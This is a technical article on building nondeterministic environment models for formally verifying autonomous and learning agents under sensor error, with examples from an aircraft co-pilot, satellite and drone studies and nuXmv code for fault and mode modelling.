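# Nondeterministic environment models for verifying learning agents under sensor error

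## The verification problem and its basic concepts

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. When the system is an autonomous agent, such as a program that helps to fly an aircraft, the proof needs both a model of the program and an environment model, which is a formal description of everything outside the agent that affects what it receives, including sensors, their errors and the people who answer its messages. Engineers can often state the limits of an input but not predict its next value. A common method therefore assumes that inputs can take any value within stated limits, so that a successful proof covers every sequence of inputs the limits allow.

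*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a software co-pilot for short city flights. Tall buildings degrade the aircraft's GPS position, so the co-pilot compares it with positions from Lidar, which measures distances by laser, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's own motion. If GPS disagrees with the other two, the co-pilot warns the pilot, who makes the final decision to accept or reject the warning. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that learns when its pilot wants to hear about an unreliable sensor. This version can switch to a reliable sensor even without the pilot's approval, if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds and the error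 is within a safety threshold.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the general verification problem as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" otherwise. With a "no", it usually also returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that violates the property.

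### States, runs and properties

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a set of transitions, each of which allows one state to follow another. In the manual of NuSMV, a long-established verification tool, a state is an assignment of values to a set of variables. For example, the co-pilot could be in a state where the GPS error is 7, the GPS is in use, the display shows no warning, and the pilot has not answered. A run begins in an initial state and follows transitions from there, normally without end. The agent and the environment model each contribute variables, and a state of the combined system assigns values to all of them.

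A model checker is a program that takes a transition system and a property and searches for a run that breaks the property. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used nuXmv, an extension of NuSMV that also handles unbounded integers and real numbers. Model checking can cover more input sequences than testing. If the GPS error can take any of 13 values at each step, five steps give 371,293 input sequences, and a tester would sample a few of them. A model checker for a finite system can cover all of them, and all longer ones, because it records the states it has reached rather than the routes to them, and its search is complete once it finds no new states.

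The simplest kind of property is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. For the co-pilot, one such property is that the throttle never exceeds 1.0. An early version of the agent violated it because a rule that compared the throttle with 0.9 left out the case of equality. Another invariant is that the system never has exactly one reliable sensor, because a sensor counts as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor, which makes the other sensor reliable too.

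Properties about the order of events need temporal operators, which describe how a condition behaves along a run.

| Operator | Meaning | Property of the co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| always, G p | p holds at every step | The throttle is always at most 1.0. |
| eventually, F p | p holds now or at some later step | The altitude eventually exceeds 10,000. |
| until, p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | The agent selects no replacement sensor until a sensor is in error and the pilot agrees. |

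Operators can be combined, as in G(p → F q), which means that whenever p happens, q happens then or later. The co-pilot team used this form to check that a GPS error over the limit always leads the agent to mark the sensor as unreliable.

The formula "p until q" requires q to happen eventually. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain their "until" property as a ban on changing the sensor too early, but a flight on which every sensor works perfectly would also violate it, because q would never happen. The proof can therefore succeed only if the environment model produces both a fault and the pilot's agreement on every run.

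When a property fails, the engineer gets a counterexample. One property of the learning version allows an unreliable sensor to remain in use only if the pilot rejected the warning, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable replacement was available one step earlier. The proof relied on the assumption that the pilot always answers. When Ganeriwala and colleagues dropped this assumption, their analysis tool returned a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the sensor in use is unreliable, a reliable alternative exists, and the pilot says nothing. In the second, the error has risen into a more serious range and the same sensor is still in use.

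### Nondeterministic choice and probability

A nondeterministic choice is one that a model leaves open without giving probabilities. Suppose that GPS errors come in whole units from 0 to 12. A nondeterministic model allows any of these errors at each step. A probabilistic model gives each error a probability, perhaps 0.6 for an error of 0 and 0.001 for an error of 12.

A nondeterministic model allows any error to occur without assigning probabilities to the errors, which is different from treating them all as equally likely. If errors were independent and equally likely, ten errors of 12 in a row would occur about once in 138 billion tries, and an engineer might reasonably ignore them. In the nondeterministic model, a proof has to hold for that run as well as for every other.

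Program code can blur the distinction between random and nondeterministic choice. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) checked a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster. The property was that if the robot believes it can leave an area, then it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. Their simulated environment chooses at random whether the robot detects somebody, but their model checker, Agent Java PathFinder, ignores the probabilities and checks the property on both branches of every random choice. A proof therefore holds for every pattern of detections, including one in which the sensors miss a person under the rubble. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses the same model checker on an agent that serves as the safety function of a ground robot.

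*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a probabilistic model in which a camera and a neural network estimate a taxiing aircraft's offset from the runway's centreline. The model sorts the offset into classes 0, 1 and 2. When the true class is 0, the network returns class 1 with probability 0.681 and the correct class with probability 0.319. Suppose a requirement fails after three wrong estimates in a row while the aircraft stays in class 0. The probabilistic model puts the chance of that at 0.681³, or about 0.32. A nondeterministic model in which the estimate may be 0 or 1 would give a counterexample but no probability.

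The number is more informative than a nondeterministic proof, but it depends on more assumptions. The error frequencies have to match those on the real runway. The model also draws each estimate independently, whereas successive camera frames look much alike, so one wrong estimate may well lead to another. If the same view always produced the same mistake, the chance of three in a row would be 0.681 instead of 0.32. A nondeterministic proof needs neither assumption, so it suits sensors whose error statistics are poorly known, but it cannot distinguish a rare failure from a frequent one.

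### Proofs over more behaviour than the real system has

A model that lets any error follow any other is usually an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. A real GPS error may drift over several seconds, while the model also allows it to jump from 0 to 12 and back. How useful a proof over such a model is depends on the kind of property being proved, as a system with three states can illustrate.

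In the state Clear, the GPS error is within its limit and the display shows no warning. In Fault, the error is over the limit and the agent has not yet warned the pilot. In Warned, the warning is on the display. We assume that real faults always last long enough for the agent to diagnose them.

| Current state | Possible next states in reality | Possible next states in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear, Fault | Clear, Fault |
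| Fault | Warned | Warned, Clear |
| Warned | Clear | Clear |

The model has one extra transition, from Fault back to Clear, in which the error disappears before the diagnosis. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found this behaviour when they checked the co-pilot without its input template, the input restrictions they took from a flight simulator.

The first property is that no warning appears without a fault, so the system never steps directly from Clear to Warned. The model contains no such transition, and every real run is also a run of the model, so no real run contains the step either. The same reasoning works for every safety property, meaning a property whose violation shows after finitely many steps. If the real system could violate such a property, the steps leading to the violation would also exist in the model, and the model checker would have found them.

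A failed check is less conclusive than a passed one. For example, when checking the property that a warning follows every fault at the very next step, the model checker reports the run Clear, Fault, Clear. The model allows this run but the real system cannot produce it, so the counterexample is spurious and does not reveal a defect in the agent. The model checker cannot distinguish spurious counterexamples from real ones, so somebody who knows the sensor has to decide.

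"Eventually" properties need more care, mostly because of how the model represents waiting. If the engineer does not know how long a diagnosis takes, they might add a transition from Fault to itself. This loop allows a delay of any length, but it also allows a run that stays in Fault for ever. The property "no warning without a fault" still holds, but "every fault eventually leads to a warning" now fails even if the engineer removes the transition from Fault to Clear. The usual fix is to add a fairness assumption, in this case that no run stays in Fault for ever. This assumption removes behaviours from the model, so the engineer must argue that the real system never shows them.

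Fisher, Dennis and Webster ran into the problem with a second robot, which lifts rubble off trapped people. If its sensors may return anything, they may never indicate that the rubble is clear, so nobody can prove that the robot will eventually believe the person is free. The researchers instead proved that if an intention to free somebody always eventually leads to the belief that the rubble is clear, then a message about a trapped person eventually leads to the belief that the person is free.

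Software that halts causes a related difficulty. If the real co-pilot hangs in Fault, which the three-state model does not allow, its run so far (Clear, then Fault) is still the beginning of a run of the model, so a safety proof still holds. A proof that a warning eventually comes does not apply, because it covers only runs that continue. An "eventually" result carries over to the real system only if the model also represents halting. Claims of possibility, such as "the aircraft can reach this altitude", do not carry over even then, because the run that supports them may be one that the model allows but the real system never produces.

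### Soar and learning from rewards

The co-pilot runs on Soar, a general software framework for agents, with a structure inspired by the human mind. As *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes, new input enters a working memory, and all rules whose conditions match the memory's contents fire in parallel. Some rules propose operators, which are possible actions inside or outside the agent. Others evaluate the proposals, for instance by marking one operator as better than another or by rejecting one. A fixed procedure then selects a single operator, and further rules apply it by changing the memory or issuing a command. If the evaluations do not settle the choice, Soar opens a subsidiary state in which the agent can reason about it. A typical rule of the co-pilot proposes the operator "takeoff" when the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9.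 Because such rules have explicit conditions and effects, they are well suited to translation into a transition system.

Soar can also learn from rewards. Some evaluation rules give an operator a number that estimates the future reward from choosing it in the present situation, and Soar adjusts this number after the operator has run. In the experiments of Ganeriwala and colleagues, the agent chose whether to warn a scripted pilot. It received +1 when its choice matched the pilot's wishes and −1 when it did not; the script called for a warning at any error of 9 or more. The agent never warns when the error is in the Normal range and always warns in the Safety range, so it learns only in the two ranges between them, Level 1 and Level 2. Laird points out that learned numbers in Soar influence a choice only when the other evaluations leave it open, so fixed rules can rule out dangerous actions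 from the start. A verifier can use this, because some requirements may hold whatever the agent has learned. The learned numbers are still part of the state, however, and each reward can change them. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the project added a learning function for the pilot's early-warning threshold and proved each requirement for the resulting system.

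### Why the environment is hard to delimit

Formal verification first succeeded with computer hardware and system software. Seshia and colleagues give the examples of cache coherence protocols, which keep several copies of the same data consistent, and device drivers, which connect an operating system to a piece of equipment. Both have a well-defined interface with their environment. The verifier may not know what the environment will do, but can usually model it as able to do anything at that interface, subject to a few constraints.

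They argue that systems based on AI are different, and give the example of an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible to list the variables that matter, let alone how they change. Even with a complete list, a model in which other road users may do anything is likely to yield so many spurious counterexamples that verification becomes useless in practice. Where a human shares control, the model must include that person too. Models of people learned from data depend on the quality of the data and on the features that a designer thought to include. Unlike a device driver, which is a fixed program, the system may also change as it learns, so the verifier has to allow for future changes or repeat the verification as they happen.

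They propose starting from the system and working outwards. The verifier looks for assumptions about the environment that guarantee the property, ideally the weakest ones, and the system must be able to monitor them efficiently while it operates. As of 2017, they had done this only in simple cases.

The argument applies only partly to the co-pilot. The co-pilot's inputs are a short list of named variables, such as throttle, altitude, airspeed, sensor error and the pilot's decision, so at its interface it resembles a device driver more than a car in traffic. But part of the difficulty has moved to a separate program, which calculates the disagreement between the sensors before the agent receives it. No proof about the agent can show that this figure captures how tall buildings affect GPS. Spurious counterexamples appeared even in this small system. With unrestricted inputs, nuXmv produced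 a run in which the throttle reached its maximum and the altitude stayed at zero.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster are less concerned about open environments. In their view, the part of an agent that makes high-level decisions rarely depends on exact sensor values, only on whether a value has crossed a threshold, so a model checker can try all combinations of inputs. They accept that the guarantee then concerns the agent's choices given its beliefs, and that a separate analysis must establish how accurate those beliefs are. This separation seems reasonable for a GPS error, since engineers can measure the sensor's accuracy. It is harder to justify for the pilot, whose answer both informs the agent's next decision and provides the reward from which it learns. The pilot's silence was enough to produce the two-step counterexample.

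## How much freedom to give the environment

An engineer building an environment model must decide which sequences of inputs to allow. The least restrictive model lets every input take any value in its range at every step. Logical assumptions can rule out some sequences, such as those where a parked aircraft changes position. A physical model is more restrictive still, because it calculates the inputs from quantities such as speed, heading and distance.

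Each restriction on the environment's inputs removes runs from the model, so a property that holds on every run with free inputs also holds under any restriction. If a property holds only under a restriction, it may fail in the real system when the actual inputs violate that restriction. Engineers still add restrictions because many useful properties fail with free inputs, and because checking a large number of possible inputs can be very slow.

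### Free inputs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, checked several agents against arbitrary combinations of perceptions, the discrete facts that an agent receives about the world. One agent controls a satellite that has to take up a position in a formation. A separate program converts continuous readings, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into perceptions such as "thruster x is broken". The researchers read this program's code to list the perceptions it could send. For the verification, they replaced the program with an environment that sends any combination of the perceptions they had selected from the list.

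Even in this environment, perceptions can change only when the agent acts. The researchers treated reasoning as instantaneous to keep the search small, so a thruster cannot break while the agent is making a decision.

A proof with free inputs covers the agent's decisions whatever information it receives, even if that information is false. For example, Dennis and colleagues proved that a cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. The proof needs no model of traffic, but it doesn't establish that the distance is actually safe. Whether it is safe depends on the formula for the safe distance, which other researchers had verified using equations for the cars' motion.

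Free inputs are good at exposing sequences that a tester would not think of. The satellite agent, for instance, had no suitable response when a thruster broke after the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre, or when a repaired thruster broke again. Simulation and testing had missed these cases. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes another defect, in which the agent tries to move to two places at once when a new instruction arrives while the satellite is returning to its path.

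Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe a similar case, involving an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. The agent never deleted the fuel reading it stored before take-off, so later in the flight it could hold two different fuel levels and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. Flight simulation had not revealed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes. After the researchers corrected the agent, the same check took almost two hours to confirm that no run violated the property, because it had to search every branch.

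The time grows with the number of perceptions. If each one can be present or absent independently, two perceptions give 4 combinations each time the agent acts, and eight give 256. Dennis and colleagues reported these results for the satellite:

| Perceptions that the environment may send | Number | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the position, receipt of a plan | 2 | 33 | 10 seconds |
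| The same, plus the breakage and fuel line of one thruster | 4 | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| The same, plus the breakage and fuel line of all three thrusters | 8 | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The researchers checked a different property in each row, and the property adds to the number of states, so the rows don't cleanly measure growth. The one-thruster property was the most complicated. When they tried to extend it to all three thrusters, the model became too large to build in a reasonable time.

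Free inputs also include combinations that look absurd, such as a report in the cruise-control example that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues say it is debatable whether this is unrealistic, since a faulty sensor could send such a report.

### Logical assumptions

With free inputs, nobody can prove that the satellite reaches its position, because the plan it needs may never arrive, just as the rubble-lifting robot may never learn that the rubble is clear. Dennis and colleagues therefore assumed that every request for a plan eventually produces one, and that carrying out a plan eventually leads the agent to believe it has arrived. Under these assumptions, they proved that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position.

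An assumption in the theorem is easier to notice than one in the environment model's code. This matters most for assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. To prove that a search robot finds a person on a three-by-three grid, the researchers had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

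The researchers also made some assumptions by leaving perceptions out of the environment. In the 33-state check, no thruster fails, because the environment never sends the perception that one is broken. They listed the permitted perceptions beside each result, so readers can see this limitation.

In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet used assumptions throughout their study of a drone that inspects pylons. The drone makes decisions using a table that maps its current situation to a set of actions. Sixteen variables describe the situation, including the battery level, the state of the communication link and whether the operator has given permission to start. These variables have 221,184 possible combinations of values, and the drone has 17 possible actions.

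The researchers began each check with no assumptions, so any combination could follow any other, which allowed about 49 billion steps. In some of these steps, a drone on a landing zone changes location without flying. When the model checker returned a counterexample like this, they added an assumption, in this case that the drone changes location only while flying, and ran the check again. They repeated this until the property held.

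Five model checkers were tried on the problem, with a limit of 20 minutes for each property. ProB, SPIN and TLC, which store states one by one, could not prove any property of the full table. NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, proved each of the four in less than 0.6 seconds. It uses formulas to represent whole sets of states, so "the battery is low" can stand for every state with a low battery, whatever the values of the other 15 variables. Alloy took between one and four seconds per property, but it searched only for counterexamples of up to 50 steps and could have missed a longer one.

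These times suggest that models with free inputs need not be slow to check if the tool is suitable. They are not directly comparable with the satellite's times, because Dinh and Holvoet checked a table that they had first compressed into short formulas, whereas Dennis and colleagues ran the agent's actual program inside the model checker. The drone study also assumes that the 16 variables always reflect the true situation, so it doesn't cover sensor error unless the engineer adds values such as "unknown".

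Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, placed the assumptions closer to the physical world. In this version, the environment model supplies numbers such as altitude, battery level and distance to the landing location. The verified system includes the rules that convert these numbers into symbols, for example the thresholds at which a battery becomes "low" or "critical". An error in a threshold is then something the model checker can find. The researchers wrote the assumptions in temporal logic and checked them with nuXmv. Two of them are:

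- G(take-off → next altitude > altitude), which means that the drone climbs whenever it executes the take-off action.
- G(¬abort), which means that the operator never aborts the mission.

The first assumption describes the physics of a working drone, and the second describes a flight on which nobody uses the abort function, one of the drone's safety functions. The second assumption is reasonable when proving that the drone eventually visits every inspection point, since an aborted mission isn't supposed to visit them all. It would be a poor assumption when proving that the drone always lands at the correct location, because the proof would leave out flights on which an abort sends the drone home early. Dinh and Holvoet avoid this problem by attaching such assumptions only to the properties that need them.

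Numerical inputs also require a choice about precision. If altitude and distance are real numbers, the model has infinitely many states, and the method nuXmv used here searches for counterexamples only up to a certain length. If they are whole numbers within fixed limits, the search can be complete, but the model is coarser than the actual readings. Dinh and Holvoet checked each version within a few seconds.

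### Physical dynamics

Some requirements concern physical quantities that a model of sensor messages doesn't contain. For example, one of the British Rules of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. As a substitute, Webster and colleagues first checked that whenever the aircraft's sensor gives a 500-foot alert during flight, the agent eventually begins an avoidance manoeuvre. The environment model contained the alert but no positions, so the proof could not establish how close the two aircraft came.

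They then built a model with headings, speeds and positions. A second aircraft approaches head-on at the same altitude and does not react. The agent turns right when the other aircraft comes within sensor range and turns back when the sensor no longer detects it. The property was now that the distance between the two aircraft never falls below 500 feet. With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model had only one run. To cover more cases, the researchers let the model checker choose any range between about 16,700 and 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the property held for all of them.

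For a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the model overestimated the smallest distance, giving 1,129 feet when a detailed flight simulator gave 820. One cause was that the aircraft in the model changed heading instantly, while the one in the simulator turned at 0.83 degrees per second. After the researchers added this turn rate, the model gave 929 feet, which was still 109 feet more than the simulator.

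The error was in the unsafe direction, but it did no harm here because 820 feet is still more than 500. If the rule had required 900 feet, even the corrected model would have passed while the simulated aircraft broke the rule. The model replaces the aircraft's path with a slightly different one instead of over-approximating it, so a safety proof about the model doesn't automatically carry over to the aircraft. An engineer could restore the guarantee by allowing a range of turn rates, positions and delays wide enough to include the real ones, but the search would take longer.

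More physical detail can also reduce the number of situations that a proof covers. Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. A free model includes both possible reports, so it covers every decision that depends on them. In a physical model, the other aircraft might follow a path that never triggers the sensor, and the model checker would then never examine the agent's response. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail. For an agent like theirs, this means checking decisions with free sensor messages and using the physical model only for requirements about distance.

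### The co-pilot's input template

The input template of the co-pilot project combines free inputs with selected physical relationships. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane to simulate flights of the AW609, an aircraft that can take off vertically. They added the relationship between throttle and altitude from the simulator to the nuXmv model, along with the thresholds at which a sensor counts as in error. The two counterexamples that nuXmv returned without the template should be treated differently from each other.

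An aircraft in working order can't stay on the ground indefinitely at full throttle, so excluding the run with full throttle and zero altitude weakens the proof only slightly. However, the altitude in the model is the number that the agent receives, and an altimeter stuck at zero or an engine failure would produce the same inputs as that run. The engineer should therefore record that the proof applies only while the engines and the altimeter work.

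In the other run, the sensor errors disappeared before the agent had diagnosed them, as real errors can. Near tall buildings, satellite signals bounce off walls and produce false positions, and these errors can come and go within seconds as the aircraft moves past gaps between the buildings. A loose connection can also cause intermittent errors. The project designed the co-pilot for flight near tall buildings, so an intermittent GPS error is one of the faults it is most likely to encounter.

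The simulator also provides much weaker evidence about sensor faults than about flight. X-Plane calculates how the aircraft responds to the throttle, but the GPS errors in this project came from a separate module in the testing interface. The duration of a simulated error therefore depended on the people and software running the test and is no guide to how long errors last in a city.

Brief errors may be harmful when they recur, even if a single one is harmless. Suppose a diagnosis takes three steps and restarts whenever the reading returns to normal. If the GPS is wrong for two steps out of every three, the agent never completes a diagnosis and the pilot receives no warning. A model where every error lasts until the diagnosis excludes this run. The model checker can then prove that every error leads to a warning, but the proof doesn't apply to a flight with intermittent errors.

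It would be better to keep brief errors in the model and narrow the property to "every error that lasts at least three steps leads to a warning". This gives a stronger result than removing brief errors from the model, which would limit the proof to flights without them. The narrower property must hold on flights with both long and brief errors, such as when the Lidar fails briefly during a long GPS fault and disturbs the diagnosis. Anyone who reads the requirement can also see the limitation. If the safety assessment shows that intermittent errors are dangerous, the engineer has to change the agent, perhaps by making it count errors over a longer period.

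### A procedure for adding constraints

The three drone and aircraft studies and the co-pilot's two counterexamples suggest the following procedure.

1. Give every input its full range, let it change to any value at every step, and check the property.
2. If the model checker returns a counterexample, decide whether the real environment could produce that sequence of inputs. Include faulty sensors and unhelpful people in the answer.
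3. If it could, the counterexample is merely unwanted, and the inputs should stay in the model. Correct the agent, or state a narrower property.
4. If it could not, add the weakest constraint that removes the impossible behaviour.
5. Record the constraint as an assumption, with the reason for believing it and the properties whose proofs depend on it.
6. Check that the constrained input generator can still produce every fault of interest, then return to the property.

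The weakest constraint that excludes an unwanted run is often much weaker than the first one that comes to mind. To exclude the run with full throttle and zero altitude, an engineer might require the altitude to rise at every step with full throttle. This would also exclude runs in which the aircraft briefly loses height in a downdraught. The weaker constraint G F(throttle < maximum ∨ altitude > 0) excludes only runs that eventually stay at full throttle and zero altitude for ever.

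With this constraint, the requirement that the altitude eventually exceeds 10,000 would still fail, because the aircraft could rise by one foot and stay there. The engineer would need a further constraint about climbing, and a reason to believe it. This takes longer than copying a whole relationship from a simulator, but it produces a list of the assumptions the proof needs. Researchers have also developed ways to compute or learn such assumptions automatically.

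The sixth step detects vacuous proofs, which succeed only because the model excludes the situations that the property is about. For each fault, the engineer uses the model checker to try to prove that the fault never occurs. This attempt should fail and produce a counterexample, which is a sample run containing the fault. If the attempt succeeds, the constraints have removed the fault from the model, and any proof about the agent's response to it is vacuous. For the co-pilot, the faults should include a GPS error while the GPS is in use, an error that ends before the diagnosis, and simultaneous errors in two sensors.

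The same check can reveal mistakes in the model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that an incorrect type declaration for one variable, the air brake, caused every property that should have failed to pass. Contradictory constraints have the same effect, because if no run satisfies all of them, any statement about every run is true. In both cases the model checker would also "prove" that the GPS never fails, and an engineer is more likely to question that result than a proof of a safety requirement.

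## Encoding sensor error ranges and operating modes

At each step, an input generator for the co-pilot supplies an error for each of the three position sensors, an answer from the pilot, and an operating mode. The project's verification models are in Loonwerks' public code repository *AHMIIAS*. The code below is a simpler illustration in the style of nuXmv. Its numbers are illustrative, except that Level 2 begins at an error of 9, as in the experiments of Ganeriwala and colleagues.

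### Free choice

```
MODULE sensor
VAR
  err : 0..12;
CONSTANTS
  Normal, Level1, Level2, Safety;
DEFINE
  range := case
    err < 6  : Normal;
    err < 9  : Level1;
    err < 12 : Level2;
    TRUE     : Safety;
  esac;

MODULE main
VAR
  gps   : sensor;
  lidar : sensor;
  imu   : sensor;
  pilot : {agree, disagree, none};
  mode  : {vertical, transition, cruise, landing, aborted};
```

The module `sensor` describes one sensor, and `main` creates three copies of it. The `case` expression converts the error into a sensor error range, using the first line whose condition is true. An error of 7 is not below 6 but is below 9, so it belongs to Level 1.

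The code does not specify how any variable starts or changes. According to a University of Edinburgh course handout, nuXmv then lets each variable take any value in its range, both at the start and at every later step. The GPS error can therefore jump from 0 to 12, the pilot can answer without being asked a question, and the aircraft can go straight from vertical flight to an aborted landing.

The error values are abstract. In the co-pilot project they stand for disagreements between the positions the sensors report, which the display shows to the pilot in terms such as "within a building" or "across town". The engineer has to decide how many metres one unit represents before comparing any limit with measurements from a real sensor.

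### Limits on change per step

Some errors change only gradually. An inertial unit works out its position by adding up small movements, so its error tends to build up over time. To express this, the engineer gives the module a parameter and adds a constraint:

```
MODULE sensor(change)
  ...
TRANS
  next(err) <= err + change & next(err) >= err - change;
```

`TRANS` introduces a condition on every transition, and `next(err)` is the error at the following step. If `main` declares the inertial unit as `sensor(2)`, an error of 7 can be followed by any whole number from 5 to 9. Declaring the GPS as `sensor(12)` puts no restriction on how its error changes between steps, which is safer for a receiver that can lose its direct satellite signal at the corner of a building.

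If an inertial error can grow by at most 2 per step, it takes at least four steps to rise from 5, the top of the Normal range, to 12. The agent therefore passes through the intermediate ranges before it reaches Safety. An unrestricted GPS error can skip them. Ganeriwala and colleagues raised the error in increments in their test trials until it reached the safety threshold, so they did not test how the agent reacts to a sudden jump.

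The limit also depends on how much time a step represents. If a step is one second, an inertial error can grow by 10 units while the co-pilot waits five seconds for the pilot. An error of 6 at the start of the wait could be in the Safety range after three seconds. A rule that lets the co-pilot switch sensors on its own only within a safety threshold should therefore use the error at the end of the wait.

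nuXmv has a special category of input variables, which looks like the obvious choice for sensor readings. However, Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues (2019), in *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual*, rule out input variables inside `next()` and on the left side of assignments. An engineer who declared the error as an input variable could not write the constraint above. The error has to be an ordinary state variable, although the amount by which it changes can be an input variable.

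### Persistent faults and recovery

A defective sensor does not give a wrong reading all the time, so it helps to represent the defect separately from the error:

```
VAR
  faulty : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(faulty) := FALSE;
  next(faulty) := case
    faulty : TRUE;
    TRUE   : {TRUE, FALSE};
  esac;
INVAR
  faulty | err <= 2;
```

The assignment has the same form as an example in the manual, where a variable that has reached 1 stays at 1. The sensor may become faulty at any step or never, and once faulty it stays faulty. The `INVAR` line, which every state must satisfy, limits a working sensor's error to 2. A faulty sensor can have any error from 0 to 12, so the model covers a permanent loose connection that causes only occasional errors.

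Other faults have a constant effect of unknown size. For example, a Lidar that finds its position on a misaligned map might always be wrong by the same distance. nuXmv's frozen variables suit this case because they keep their initial value for the whole run. With `FROZENVAR offset : 3..12`, a single proof covers every constant offset from 3 to 12, but not offsets that change during the flight.

Constraints that look reasonable separately can remove a fault from the model when they are combined. Suppose the engineer wants every fault of the inertial unit to be noticeable and adds `INVAR faulty -> err >= 6`. A working unit has an error of at most 2, and the error can grow by at most 2 per step, so the next error is at most 4 and a working unit can never become faulty. A proof that the agent responds correctly to inertial faults would then succeed vacuously, because the model contains no such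 faults.

For temporary faults, the engineer replaces the assignment with `next(faulty) := {TRUE, FALSE}`. A fault can then end after one step, come back repeatedly or last for the whole flight.

Forcing the fault to end is riskier because it can create states with no successor. Suppose the code makes every inertial fault end after three steps. If the error rises from 2 to 8 during those steps, it must then return to 2 in a single step, but the limit on change allows it to fall only to 6, so the run stops. Properties over infinite runs do not cover runs that stop, so the check covers only faults whose error never exceeds 6. nuXmv's `check_fsm` command can find states with no successor.

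FBK, the research institute that develops NuSMV and nuXmv, warns that free-form constraints on transitions are flexible but can be inconsistent. Assignments are safer because nuXmv allows only one per variable and forbids circular dependencies, which guarantees that the assignments on their own have a solution. nuXmv also reports an error if an assignment gives a variable a value outside its range, whereas a `TRANS` constraint with the same mistake just removes the transition. A practical compromise is to use assignments for faults and modes, and constraints only for relationships that assignments cannot express easily, such as the limit on change.

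A fairness assumption can require the sensor to recover eventually without fixing when. `JUSTICE !faulty` restricts temporal properties to runs in which the sensor works infinitely often, so every fault eventually ends. But if faults are permanent, as in the code above, the same line excludes every run that contains a fault. The model checker would then prove `G !faulty`, which is the warning sign of a vacuous proof.

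If brief errors stay in the model, a counter can identify the longer ones:

```
VAR
  age : 0..3;
ASSIGN
  init(age) := 0;
  next(age) := case
    next(err) < 12 : 0;
    age < 3        : age + 1;
    TRUE           : 3;
  esac;
```

The counter reaches 3 when the error has been in the Safety range for three steps in a row. The requirement that every such error leads to a warning becomes `G(gps.age = 3 -> F gps_warning)`, where `gps_warning` belongs to the agent. The counter only records the error, so it does not exclude any run. It counts Safety errors because only those always require a warning.

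### Mode-dependent limits

The operating mode can affect both how a sensor behaves and how serious an error is. The co-pilot's Soar agent distinguishes vertical from horizontal flight and has rules for transition, landing and aborted landing. These correspond to the five modes in the code, which the engineer can put in order:

```
ASSIGN
  init(mode) := vertical;
  next(mode) := case
    mode = vertical   : {vertical, transition};
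    mode = transition : {transition, cruise};
    mode = cruise     : {cruise, landing};
    mode = landing    : {landing, aborted};
    TRUE              : {aborted, cruise};
  esac;
DEFINE
  gps_change := case
    mode = cruise & next(mode) = cruise : 3;
    TRUE                                : 12;
  esac;
```

Declaring the GPS as `sensor(gps_change)` lets its error change by at most 3 per step during cruise, when the aircraft is above the buildings, and leaves the error unrestricted otherwise. The condition also checks the next mode because the aircraft may descend between the buildings during the step from cruise to landing. If the limit depended only on the current mode, the model would exclude a larger change in error during that step.

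Bozzano and colleagues use a similar pattern in an example with two states. At each step, an input increases a running total by at most 0.01 in one state and at most 0.02 in the other. The total returns to zero after reaching 0.10 in the first state or 0.20 in the second. The property is that the total never exceeds 0.3. A total that starts at zero always stays below 0.22, but the example allows any starting total from zero upwards, so a total of 1 would violate the property before the first step. Limiting the change per step therefore keeps the total within a bound only if its initial value is also limited.

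Modes also affect the ranges themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used horizontal and vertical thresholds that depend on the aircraft's height above the ground. A small position error may be harmless at cruising height but dangerous a few metres above a landing pad. In the illustrative model, the landing thresholds could each be 3 units lower:

| Sensor error range | Error while landing | Error in other modes |
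|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0–2 | 0–5 |
| Level 1 | 3–5 | 6–8 |
| Level 2 | 6–8 | 9–11 |
| Safety | 9–12 | 12 |

In the code, the module takes a second parameter, `tight`, which is 3 during landing and 0 otherwise. The first comparison in the `case` expression becomes `err + tight < 6`, and the other two change in the same way.

An error of 9 falls in Level 2 during cruise but in Safety once landing begins, even if the sensor's reading has not changed. A pilot may have taught the agent not to warn at Level 2, but the agent must warn then. An agent that evaluated its sensors only when a reading changed would miss the change of mode and fail to warn. The model checker can find this defect only if the generator allows the mode to change while the error stays the same.

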